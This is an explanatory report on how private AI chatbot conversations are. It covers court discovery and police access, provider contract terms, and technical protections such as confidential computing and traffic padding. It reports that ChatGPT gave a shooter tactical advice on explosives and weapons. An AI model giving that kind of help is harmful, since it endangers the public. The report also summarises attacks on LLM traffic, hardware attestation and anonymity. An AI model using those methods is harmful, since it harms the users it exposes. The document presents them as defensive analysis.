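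In Michigan, Sohyon Warner represented herself in a lawsuit against her former employer, Gilbarco. The company asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the case, and Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused, treating the material as her work product. A party can lose that protection by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti reasoned that typing into ChatGPT discloses nothing to an adversary because ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

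The Michigan decision and Rakoff's are compatible except on what it means to type something into a chatbot, although RoboRhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence* (2026) describes them as opposites. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but worked without their involvement. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), another federal judge protected prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT. So the courts have been most willing to protect prompts written by the person running the case. None of these rulings binds other judges.

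More than a dozen major American law firms have since advised clients on making their chats less likely to end up in court, according to *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers*. Whether the supplier can get the clerk's chat may depend on who gave her the task. If she asked a chatbot about the price clauses out of curiosity, the supplier could probably get the chat. If her employer's lawyer had told her to analyse them for the lawsuit, using the company's account, her employer would have a good argument for withholding it.

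After the preservation order, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" and wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Such a privilege would have protected R.K.C.'s question about his father. It might also have protected the wildfire suspect's chats, and it would give OpenAI a stronger reason to refuse demands like the publishers'. But privilege for doctors and lawyers comes with professional duties that a chatbot company does not have.

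### Police powers in Canada

Canadian police have similar tools, but Canadian courts have been more protective of information that people give to companies. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), a guide by a Canadian lawyer, explains that police can order a company to keep data on their own authority, with no judge's approval. At that stage they need only a reasonable suspicion that someone committed an offence and that the data will help the investigation. American federal law gives investigators a comparable power over email companies.

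Canadian police normally need a production order to read the data. A judge or justice must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to believe, not merely suspect, that an offence has taken place and that the data will provide evidence of it. Police with a warrant can also search a suspect's phone or laptop.

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches wherever they can reasonably expect privacy. Canada's Supreme Court has applied this to the subscriber details behind someone's internet use (2014), to text messages that have already reached another person's phone (2017) and to IP addresses (2024). Lee sees a strong argument that chatbot conversations are protected too, though she knows of no Canadian appeal court that has decided this. The text message ruling is in tension with Stein's remark that ChatGPT users gave up their conversations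 voluntarily, though he was weighing privacy in a civil lawsuit, not a police search.

If the police get the chats lawfully, a defendant will find them hard to exclude. Canadian prosecutors have to prove that a confession was voluntary only if the suspect made it to a person in authority, such as a police officer, and a chatbot isn't one. Lee also says that lawyer-client privilege doesn't cover questions someone asks a chatbot. Prosecutors still have to show that the records are authentic.

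Many AI companies are based abroad, so Canadian police may need help under a treaty, which takes time. Lee warns people not to rely on the delay.

### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

The Tumbler Ridge conversations became public through the lawsuits against OpenAI in California. The plaintiffs already had the shooter's chat logs, and the dispute was over whether the public could read them too. American court filings are generally open to the public, and a party that wants to keep one secret has to give a good reason.

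OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep all the logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 she refused, finding that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. A blanket request was "particularly inappropriate", she wrote, because the press had already published many of the messages. The Canadian Press reported how she dealt with OpenAI's other arguments:

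- OpenAI cited the Canadian police investigation into the shooting, but the police had not asked her to seal the logs.
- It referred to British Columbia's privacy law. Corley found the reference vague, and noted that no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. The provincial government opposed sealing.
- It relied on the Stored Communications Act, but had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

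Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covered its chatbot. Another company could argue the point better, and other judges don't have to follow her. Still, the supplier's lawyers in the clerk's case could now cite her decision if they wanted to subpoena a provider.

The privacy argument was weak partly because the user was dead. Only OpenAI was defending her privacy, and it also had an obvious interest in keeping ChatGPT's replies out of the news. If the user had been alive, Corley might have heard from someone with more to lose than the defendant.

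She granted the plaintiffs' request for narrow redactions, which cover conversations in which ChatGPT gave "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons and, according to Lee, some names for safety reasons. She declined their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the lawsuits.

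The rest became public on 8 December, the date Corley had set. The documents reveal what ChatGPT advised the shooter on the day of the attack, according to *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026). Corley gave the two sides 14 days from her ruling to discuss how to file the conversations about weapons under seal.

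## Which promises and settings held when tested?

OpenAI promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, but a judge later ordered the company to keep them. Scanners and AI providers make many such promises, and most are never tested. A control has held only if it came under pressure, for example from a legal order, a software fault, a hurried user or a commercial change at the service, and the data was not exposed. Until then the control is untested, however carefully the company has worded it.

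Passing one test also proves little about the others. For example, a contract clause upheld in court won't protect data if a programmer connects the wrong tool.

### VirusTotal's rules

VirusTotal tells users to upload only what they wish to share publicly. Under its *Terms of Service* (2021), they also agree not to "knowingly" submit confidential, commercially sensitive or personal data without lawful permission. Carrier Management described a similar warning in 2019, so users had already agreed to the rule when OTORIO found thousands of factory project files on the service.

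The rule failed because it relies on a person thinking about each file. If an engineer at the clerk's employer connects the company's mail filter to VirusTotal and the filter uploads the supplier's contract, neither the engineer nor the clerk has knowingly submitted it, so it isn't clear that anyone broke the rule. VirusTotal also bans files that fall under American arms-export law, but a mail filter can't easily tell a controlled engineering drawing from an ordinary one.

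Under its terms, VirusTotal has no obligation to check uploaded files and accepts almost no liability for damage. This determines who is liable for a mistake, but it doesn't keep the file private. The supplier whose prices are in the uploaded contract never agreed to those terms.

VirusTotal also screens the customers who can read uploaded files. It allows them to use samples only to detect and prevent malware, and forbids searching the samples for information that identifies private individuals. SafeBreach's researchers tested these limits in 2022 when they collected stolen passwords. The published accounts do not mention any attempt by VirusTotal to stop them. DirectDefense and OTORIO had also read other companies' files.

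All three were security companies, which the screening is meant to admit. Their work shows that screening barely limits what a customer can read once admitted, but not whether VirusTotal would turn a criminal away. Further tests might be risky for researchers, because VirusTotal bans uses that could harm its interests or anyone else's, and lists trying to "prove or disprove a concept" as an example.

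Anyone who accidentally uploads a confidential file can request its removal through a contact form, and VirusTotal promises to do everything it can. VirusTotal quickly took down its own customer list but left up almost all of the stolen passwords that SafeBreach reported. Removal also does not retrieve the copies that VirusTotal sends to its partners as soon as a file arrives.

### Labels, opt-ins and account settings

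The Traffic Light Protocol failed in the same way as VirusTotal's terms when German organisations uploaded security warnings marked green and amber. A person can obey the label, but an upload script doesn't check it, and any penalty comes only after the document has been exposed. An organisation could set its mail filter to check for these labels before uploading files, but most confidential documents, including the clerk's contract, don't have one.

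Opt-in sharing did better. Carbon Black left uploads to VirusTotal off by default, and nearly half of its customers kept them off even though its installation staff reportedly recommended turning them on. Those customers' files were not uploaded. Among customers who turned uploads on, an administrator saw the warning, but the programmers whose files contained passwords may not have. A software fault also uploaded documents from some Macs along with the programs, although no customer had agreed to share documents.

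ChatGPT's checkbox for making shared chats searchable was also off by default, and the warning was shown to the person whose chat would be exposed. Tens of thousands of conversations still appeared in Google's results, so an opt-in protects people who ignore the checkbox better than people who rush through the dialog.

Customers of urlscan.io could choose private scans for a whole account, but many connected programs ignored the setting and submitted public scans, according to PortSwigger. Fabian Bräunlein, a co-founder of Positive Security, pointed out that an attacker could sometimes open a new account in an employee's name instead of taking over an existing one. Many workplace services let anyone with an email address at a company's domain join and read its internal chats or code. If a mail filter published the sign-up link, an attacker could use it to join.

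urlscan.io's later fix, a maximum visibility for everyone in a team, is a stronger kind of control because it doesn't depend on each connected program behaving well. The links that leaked in 2025 do not show whether it has held, since a public scan doesn't reveal the submitter's account settings.

### What AI providers promise businesses

Business contracts with AI providers protect data much more than VirusTotal's terms do. Under the contract OpenAI published in May 2025, the customer keeps its rights in what it submits and owns the replies. Ownership alone would give little protection, because people who upload files to VirusTotal also keep whatever rights they had. More usefully, OpenAI promises to use the data only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and not to use it to improve its products unless the customer explicitly agrees.

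Similarly, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) ruled out training on content from "paid Services". A later version quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, omits "paid", so the promise now covers more. Google also promises not to train on its business customers' data without permission.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business that turns on "Development Partner Mode" lets Anthropic train on whatever it submits. An employee therefore can't be sure that a business account rules out training without knowing how her administrators have configured it.

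The supplier has no such protection. By pasting in the supplier's terms, the clerk's employer confirms that it had the right to do so. If the supplier sued OpenAI over the contract, the employer would have to cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI's agreement also bars outsiders from enforcing it, so the supplier would have to pursue the employer instead.

**Other companies.** OpenAI uses outside companies to process some data and is liable for what they do, within the limits of its contract. Its data-processing addendum, in force since January 2026, gives customers 30 days to object to a new company (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI may announce the addition in a blog post, so customers who want an email have to subscribe. If the two sides can't agree, either can end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees.

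Connected apps fall outside this arrangement. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer that enables an app instructs OpenAI to send relevant parts of the conversation to that app, and OpenAI takes no responsibility for another company's app after that. Even if an administrator vets OpenAI's list of suppliers, a colleague could quickly connect an app that the review didn't cover.

**Legal demands.** OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer before it discloses confidential data under legal compulsion, if the law allows. In the addendum, it also promises to tell customers about police requests for personal data. Anthropic's 2024 terms included a similar duty to notify customers of compelled disclosure.

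These promises concern disclosure, so a preservation order may not trigger them. In 2025, OpenAI published its explanation to users, including the API customers whose data was covered, 23 days after it was ordered to keep chats. Notice also only gives customers a chance to object, and they have to receive it in time to do so.

**Changes to the terms.** OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes it judges to be material. Customers with a signed order form keep their old terms, but the new terms apply to services and features launched after they signed, starting from first use. Because AI companies release new models every few months, an employer that negotiated favorable terms can lose some of them by switching to a newer model.

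A signed order form is the best place for an important promise, because it takes precedence over OpenAI's standard terms if they conflict. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed changes on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively.

**Remedies.** Suppose a provider carelessly exposes the clerk's contract, and her employer, which pays the provider $40,000 a year, loses a $2 million deal as a result. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract, the employer could claim the lost profits, because breaches of confidentiality are exempt from the general ban on such claims. But it could recover at most $40,000, the previous 12 months' fees, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately. Anthropic's 2024 terms excluded lost profits even for a breach of confidentiality, and capped other damages at a year's fees.

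Anthropic limits its liability even further for beta services, capping it at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is still in public beta, so a bank that adopts it now should check whether that cap applies.

OpenAI's customers also have to take most disputes to private arbitration and can't join a class action. A provider that compensated one customer for a breach might therefore never have to tell its other customers.

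### Zero data retention under a court order

The 2025 preservation order was the hardest public test of an AI provider's data promises. OpenAI says zero data retention (ZDR) held because the company had no data from ZDR customers to preserve. This fits the wording of the order, which covered logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted.

Team and standard API customers relied on a weaker promise, that OpenAI would delete their data. OpenAI kept the data without breaking its contract with them, which lets it keep data when the law requires. ChatGPT Enterprise chats were exempt only because the judge excluded them. OpenAI had stored those chats too, so a different judge could have included them.

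ZDR's success doesn't guarantee that the newer systems will hold up. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing both need a stored copy of prompts, which the customer can hold. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers. The supplier in the clerk's case could more simply request the logs from her employer in discovery. Under the original ZDR, those logs would exist only if the employer had chosen to keep them.

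### Zero data retention when the models changed

In June 2026, Anthropic itself imposed a 30-day retention requirement for its most capable models. Under its terms, its right to keep and review prompts sent to these models now explicitly "supersedes" earlier promises such as zero data retention (ZDR).

The change also reached customers using Claude through another company's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic normally has no access to customers' prompts. For covered models, customers agree that Anthropic may keep and review their prompts, and must confirm this to Amazon. The stored copies stay in Amazon's cloud, but a business that chose Bedrock to avoid dealing with Anthropic would still have to accept it as a processor of its data.

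However, the change did not expose anyone's data without warning. A ZDR customer that did nothing could not use the new models, but its data stayed protected. That default was much safer than the faulty XSOAR update.

Some customers refused to expose their data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its secret questions. It had to go without the model as a result. A hospital or law firm that depended on having the best model would have found that choice harder.

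Anthropic's temporary concession in September shows large customers have some bargaining power. But Anthropic now calls the original arrangement "legacy zero data retention" in its developer documentation, which suggests it expects customers to move to the newer system. OpenAI's promise to keep offering ZDR also has exceptions, so it could face the same pressure.

### No training on business data

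Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. OpenAI makes the same commitment by default for its business products. No court or regulator is publicly known to have found that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google broke this promise.

That is limited reassurance, because customers can't inspect the training data. OpenAI lets customers audit it once a year at their own expense where data protection law requires it, but it may be able to offer a summary of existing audit reports instead. The independent audits described in its contract cover security policies and controls, not what went into a model. A customer would probably have to prove any breach in private arbitration.

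The closest thing to a test came when OpenAI's agents leaked 53 users' images. If business data had been mixed in with the consumer data, some of it might have appeared too. But the sample is tiny, and OpenAI did the checking itself.

The promise is still useful because it gives the provider a strong reason to keep the data separate. A proven breach could lose it many of its largest customers. But the promise remains untested, and an employer shouldn't treat it as a reason to send data whose exposure would do serious harm.

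### What regulators have done

Regulators have punished companies for breaking promises about data, mostly promises to consumers. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case. Avast had told users that its software would protect them from online tracking, but the FTC alleged that the company had collected their browsing records and sold them through a subsidiary. The settlement banned Avast from selling browsing data for advertising and required it to delete the data the subsidiary had received and any algorithms built from it.

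The FTC had required something similar of Everalbum, a photo storage company, in 2021. Everalbum had promised to delete users' photos when they deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them. The company had to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. This remedy would matter if an AI provider trained a model on chats it had promised not to use, because deleting the chats would not remove anything the model had memorised.

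Changing a promise can also be unlawful. In 2023 the FTC settled with the genetic testing company 1Health, which had changed its privacy policy to let it share data with more kinds of companies, including data it had already collected. In February 2024 the agency warned that a company could break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow AI training on data it already held. Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms was easier to defend, because the company asked existing users to choose whether their data could be used for training.

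South Korea's privacy regulator found a clearer failure at the AI provider DeepSeek. In April 2025 it reported that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to another Chinese company, Volcano Engine, without the users' consent. DeepSeek had stopped the transfers by then, and the regulator told it to have the transferred prompts destroyed. Users could not have discovered the transfers from their own accounts, so their best chance of finding out was probably a regulator with the power to question the company.

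Businesses can't rely on the same help. Contracts between companies usually leave the customer to enforce its own rights, and regulators often step in only once personal data is involved. The clerk's contract contains a few names and many prices, and her employer most wants to protect the prices.

The results below count a control as held only where an event tested it.

| Control | Test | Result |
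|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal's ban on confidential uploads | Automatic uploads by mail and security software | Failed |
| VirusTotal's screening of subscribers | Searches by security companies, including SafeBreach in 2022 | Barely limited what approved customers could read; no public test of whether it keeps criminals out |
| Removal from VirusTotal on request | Stolen passwords in 2022, VirusTotal's customer list in 2023 | Worked in part, and too late to recall copies |
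| Traffic Light Protocol markings | Automatic uploads of German security warnings | Failed |
| Opt-in sharing with a warning | Carbon Black in 2017, ChatGPT's search box in 2025 | Held for people who left it off; often failed for those who turned it on |
| urlscan.io's account-wide privacy setting | Connected tools that ignored it | Failed; the later team maximum has no public test |
| Deletion within 30 days at OpenAI | Preservation order of 2025 | Failed for consumers, the Team plan and standard API customers |
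| Exclusion of ChatGPT Enterprise | Preservation order of 2025 | Held, after the judge confirmed it |
| ZDR at OpenAI | Preservation order of 2025 | Held |
| ZDR for new models at Anthropic | Retention rule of June 2026 | Existing models kept it; new models required retention, with exceptions since September |
| No training on business data | None that outsiders could check | Untested |

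## Which technical controls have held?

The preservation order did not affect prompts sent under zero data retention because OpenAI had not stored them. Technical controls also aim to limit what another company receives, keeps or can read, so the sender relies less on that company's promises. The standard for "held" is the same as for contracts.

### Running the model locally

The clerk's employer could run an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. The contract would then never leave the company, and no provider could keep it, review it or train on it. Mustafa and colleagues used this approach to screen screenshots of strangers' private pages. The employer would have to buy and maintain the machines, and it would give up commercial models whose makers don't release the parameters.

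A local model doesn't hide the contract from everyone. The chat program may save the conversation, and a thief or the supplier's lawyers could still get it. If the model can search the web, its search terms also go to the search company.

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 machines running Ollama, a popular program for open models, that anyone on the internet could reach. A stranger can put questions to the model on such a machine but does not automatically see the owner's earlier prompts, so the figure does not measure leaked conversations. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and users who keep that setting avoid the problem.

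### Sending only a hash

A hash lookup sends the scanning service only a fingerprint of the file, called a hash. Nobody can turn the hash of a contract back into text, but short or predictable files are less safe because their contents can be guessed. Suppose an employer sends all staff the same plain-text letter, with only the salary changed. Someone with the template and the hash of one letter could write out a version for every whole-pound salary from £20,000 to £120,000, hash all 100,001 and find the match in about a second.

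Carbon Black's customers provide the best test of hash lookup. The lookups did not expose the files' contents, but the automatic uploads that followed did. A company that uses hash lookup to keep its files private therefore has to decide how to check a file when the service doesn't recognize its hash. It could scan the file with antivirus software on its own machines or open it in a sandbox it runs itself.

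A similar control for links reveals even less. In Chrome's standard protection mode, the browser hashes the web address and sends Google only the first 32 bits of the hash. Google returns all the full hashes of known dangerous addresses that begin with those bits, and the browser checks for a match. Another company relays the request, so Google doesn't see the user's network address. Because Google never receives the full web address, it couldn't publish a password-reset link that someone checked this way. But the check only recognises pages Google already considers dangerous, so it misses new ones, as hash lookup misses new malware. Chrome's "enhanced" mode catches more of them by sending Google the web address itself.

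### Removing names and secrets

An employer can mask sensitive details before it sends a prompt to a commercial model. Software on the employer's own machines finds names, account numbers and passwords and replaces each with a label such as "PERSON_1". It records what each label replaced, so it can put the original details back into the reply.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that masks personal details in text and that a company can run itself. On a public benchmark it found about 98% of the personal details, and about 94% of what it masked was personal. Its accuracy is high, but the chance of missing something grows with the number of personal details in a document. If a document contains 50 personal details and each has an independent 2% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

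The filter also does worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In one of OpenAI's tests, its F1 score, which combines the two measures above, rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained it further on examples from the field in question. A hospital or law firm should therefore test the filter on its own documents before relying on it. OpenAI warns that masking personal details this way does not make a text anonymous.

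The text that remains after redaction can still identify people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to match supposedly anonymous online accounts to their owners. In the best case, they identified 68% of the users, with 90% of matches correct. They worked from people's accumulated posts, so a single prompt would be harder to trace, but a year of one employee's prompts might not be.

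Redaction works best for details that the model doesn't need. The clerk can remove her supplier's name without making the answer worse, but she has to leave in the price formula because her question is about it, so masking does little for her.

### Scanning in private

A private scan sends the whole file but limits who receives it. VirusTotal's private service deletes files after a day by default, but according to its API documentation a customer can choose any retention period up to 28 days.

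The customer also decides whether the sandbox may connect to the internet. With a connection, analysts can see what a malicious file downloads, but a document may load an image from its sender's server, so the sender learns that somebody has opened it. Without one, some malware does nothing and looks harmless.

Paying for VirusTotal's private service does not switch a company's existing tools over to it. The API has separate addresses for private and ordinary scans, so a mail filter that an engineer connected years ago will keep sending files to the ordinary one until somebody changes it.

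Hybrid Analysis has separate settings for sharing a file with unaffiliated companies and for letting other users download it. In its API, sharing with companies is off by default and community access is on, so someone who checks only that no third party will get the file could miss that other users can. ANY.RUN's paying customers can restrict an analysis to themselves, their team or people who have its link. The link option is weaker because people can forward the link.

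In the known cases, files and links became public because they were never submitted as private. The people who submitted Adobe documents to ANY.RUN used its free plan, and XSOAR scanned links publicly even when customers had chosen private scans. None of these cases tested whether the companies protect private submissions from intruders.

An intruder got into ANY.RUN in 2024. According to the company, an employee opened a suspicious link in its own sandbox and typed real login details into the fake page. The attacker had access to the employee's mailbox for about three weeks. ANY.RUN said its service was unaffected. The incident shows a general limit of sandboxes, which isolate malware but can't protect a password that someone types into them.

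### Logs that the customer keeps

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which resulted from the dispute over 30-day retention, can leave stored prompts with the customer. Both are for businesses, so neither would cover the clerk's personal account.

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's API key and spends a week using it to plan a break-in at another company. With Anthropic's system fully switched on, the prompts go to the bank's cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. Automated software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. When it detects the thief's pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the bank can fetch from its storage or feed into its usual security software. According to Pogorelec, the case contains no prompts or replies, so the bank's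 analyst has to look up the conversations in the bank's archive. She sees that the employee could not have written them and cancels the key.

OpenAI's system also sends the bank the full alert. OpenAI can use the category and severity it receives to decide whether to act against the account, so its staff could restrict a customer without reading anything the customer wrote. A bank that shares the conversation to appeal gives up some of the secrecy it signed up for.

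| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where prompts sit | The customer's cloud storage, if it chooses this | The customer's own systems; in August OpenAI was also developing encrypted storage on its servers |
| Who controls the keys | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer |
| What the provider learns | Not specified in the announcement | Category and severity |
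| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, though OpenAI can act on the signal |
| Stage | Public beta since November 2026 | Testing with early customers since August 2026 |

In Anthropic's system, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a customer has to turn on each one. A bank that turned on only the keys might wrongly assume that nobody at Anthropic could review its flagged prompts.

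Customer-managed keys also protect less than their name suggests. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* explains that the customer creates a key in Amazon's key service and then gives Anthropic access to it. Anthropic needs this access because its monitoring software can't search text that it can't decrypt. Amazon's service can log each use of the key, and the customer can withdraw access, but withdrawal doesn't recall anything the software has already read. The rule that only automated systems may read the text still depends on how the provider has built and configured them.

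The safeguard software may not belong to the company that made the model. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. A bank that already uses that cloud therefore doesn't have to trust a new company with its data.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the security industry has long worked with derived signals, so the main difficulty with systems that detect abuse without retaining enterprise data is checking them. To judge what the software retains and what leaves it, customers need the technical details that OpenAI left out of its August preview and deferred to a later white paper.

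The customer now has to investigate alerts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the alert queue "is now yours to staff". A large bank already employs analysts who can do this, but a small firm might leave an alert unread over a weekend while a thief keeps working. The design also depends on the customer being honest. If the person misusing the model runs the customer's security team, the alert goes to that person.

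The customer's archive could leak, as well as being open to discovery in a lawsuit. An employee could leave the storage open to the internet, as happened at 302.ai, and a thief who broke into the bank would find its prompts in one place. Deleting prompts as soon as they are no longer needed for monitoring would limit the damage, but once the bank expected to be sued, it would have to stop deleting relevant logs and might keep them longer than monitoring requires. When Anthropic announced the system, it did not say how long the rolling window was, as Help Net Security noted. That makes it harder to know when prompts can be deleted and to judge whether an attacker could escape detection by working slowly.

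Neither system has faced a public test like the 2025 preservation order. Some customers will soon have to decide whether to rely on Anthropic's system. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers keep zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 only until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Amazon plans to let customers in the programme use their own storage and keys for those checks.

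### Checking the server before sending

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt in transit and on the provider's disks. But the model can only compute a reply from readable text, so the prompt sits unprotected in the server's memory, where an administrator or an intruder might copy it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the model's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, which is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading it.

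A customer can't see from a distance whether a server really works this way, so the server has to prove it. The process is called attestation, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares it to proving that a vault is authentic before anyone puts valuables inside. It works roughly like this:

1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads.
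2. The processor signs the hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that server can read it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

The signature shows which software is running, but not whether the software is safe. If the approved program saved every prompt, the hashes would still match, so someone independent has to be able to examine the program.

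Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, goes furthest in letting outsiders check the software that processes users' data. Apple publishes its server software and records the hash of each version in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. An iPhone sends requests only to servers whose software appears in the log. If Apple secretly installed a version that saved prompts, iPhones would not send requests to servers running it. If Apple listed that version in the log, researchers could inspect it.

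Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no tool that would let Apple's engineers log in and inspect them, and they delete each request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer one person's requests to a compromised server. Companies rarely invite experts to test their promises about data, but Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds a way to run their own code on the system.

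Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, works on similar principles. The phone checks Google's servers before sending anything, and relays hide where the request came from. But *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for such services, says Google's assurances are difficult to verify because the software is closed and Google has not released a copy for inspection.

Google let the security company NCC Group examine the system in 2025. The reviewers found a timing weakness in the relays that might unmask a user under some conditions, which Google considered low-risk because many people use the system at once. They also found three flaws in the attestation process, most of which could interrupt the service, and Google said it was working on fixes. They concluded that the design strongly limited the risk of exposure unless Google as an organisation decided to expose the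 data. This protects well against a curious employee but less well against Google acting under government pressure, where Apple's public log would matter most.

Business customers of AI providers are only starting to get something similar. On 25 November 2026 OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. The service runs OpenAI's models in attested environments. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI is still building the computing capacity for a wider release and has given no date. Anthropic has published a paper describing how such a system could work, but *OpenPcc* notes that the paper gives only an overview, with no implementation that others could deploy.

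Combining confidential computing with customer-held logs could solve part of the problem with keys. A customer could check which monitoring software will read its archive before granting access, instead of taking the provider's word that only approved software does. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues for this approach in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists unsolved problems with it, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update changes the hashes, so somebody has to examine the new version before customers' devices accept it, and reviewers may not be able to keep up with a provider that updates its software every week.

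*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cautions that these systems don't give the guarantees of end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the chip manufacturer, the companies that run the relays, and the software that checks for abuse. A sealed server also doesn't protect a prompt that the model sends to an outside tool.

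### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have tested the hardware behind confidential computing harder than any other control here, and it has not always held. In autumn 2025, two teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat protections that Intel and AMD sell for this purpose. *Battering RAM*, led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a device that cost about $50. *TEE.fail*, by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover the secret keys that processors use for attestation from servers with the newer DDR5 memory.

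Losing those keys is worse than losing the data on one machine. Someone who has a key can falsely certify that an unprotected computer is protected, and a customer's device that trusts the signature will send its prompts there. *TEE.fail* showed that this could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on attestation by the main processor.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. The researchers think a full fix would require a different kind of memory encryption in future hardware. Until then, customers depend on locked data centres and on manufacturers revoking keys known to have leaked.

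The company that runs a server and its technicians can attach a device to the server's memory, but a remote criminal can't. Confidential computing is meant to protect data from the company and its technicians. The attacks therefore leave the clerk's contract well protected against a remote intruder but less well protected against a determined insider. They would also be a slow way to collect many people's prompts, because the insider would have to tamper with machines one by one or divert customers to a fake.

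Flaws that an attacker can use without touching the machine are easier to repair. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious operator interfere with programs inside a protected virtual machine. AMD released an update to the processors' internal code. The signed attestation statement includes the version of that code, so a customer can refuse to send data to a server that hasn't installed the update.

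### What encrypted traffic reveals

A sealed server does not hide that somebody is using it. Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece. In November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft reported in *Whisper Leak* that these patterns can reveal a conversation's topic.

Researchers tested 28 models. For each, they trained software to distinguish questions about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from ordinary questions, using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted data. For many models, the software scored above 98% on a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers then estimated how it would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For many models, they estimated that an observer could set the software to flag only conversations on the topic and still catch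 5 to 20% of them. The observer would need access to the encrypted traffic, which an internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network might have.

The software recognised a topic it had been trained on but did not recover any text, so the clerk's prices would stay hidden. Someone asking about an illness or a protest might have more to fear, because the topic itself is sensitive. Confidential computing wouldn't have helped, since the software didn't need to read the server's memory.

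OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced protections after Microsoft reported the problem. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a reply, so the size of the piece no longer shows the length of the words. McDonald and Bar Or tested this kind of padding, as well as sending words in larger groups and inserting dummy data. Each method made the topic harder to guess, but none hid it completely.
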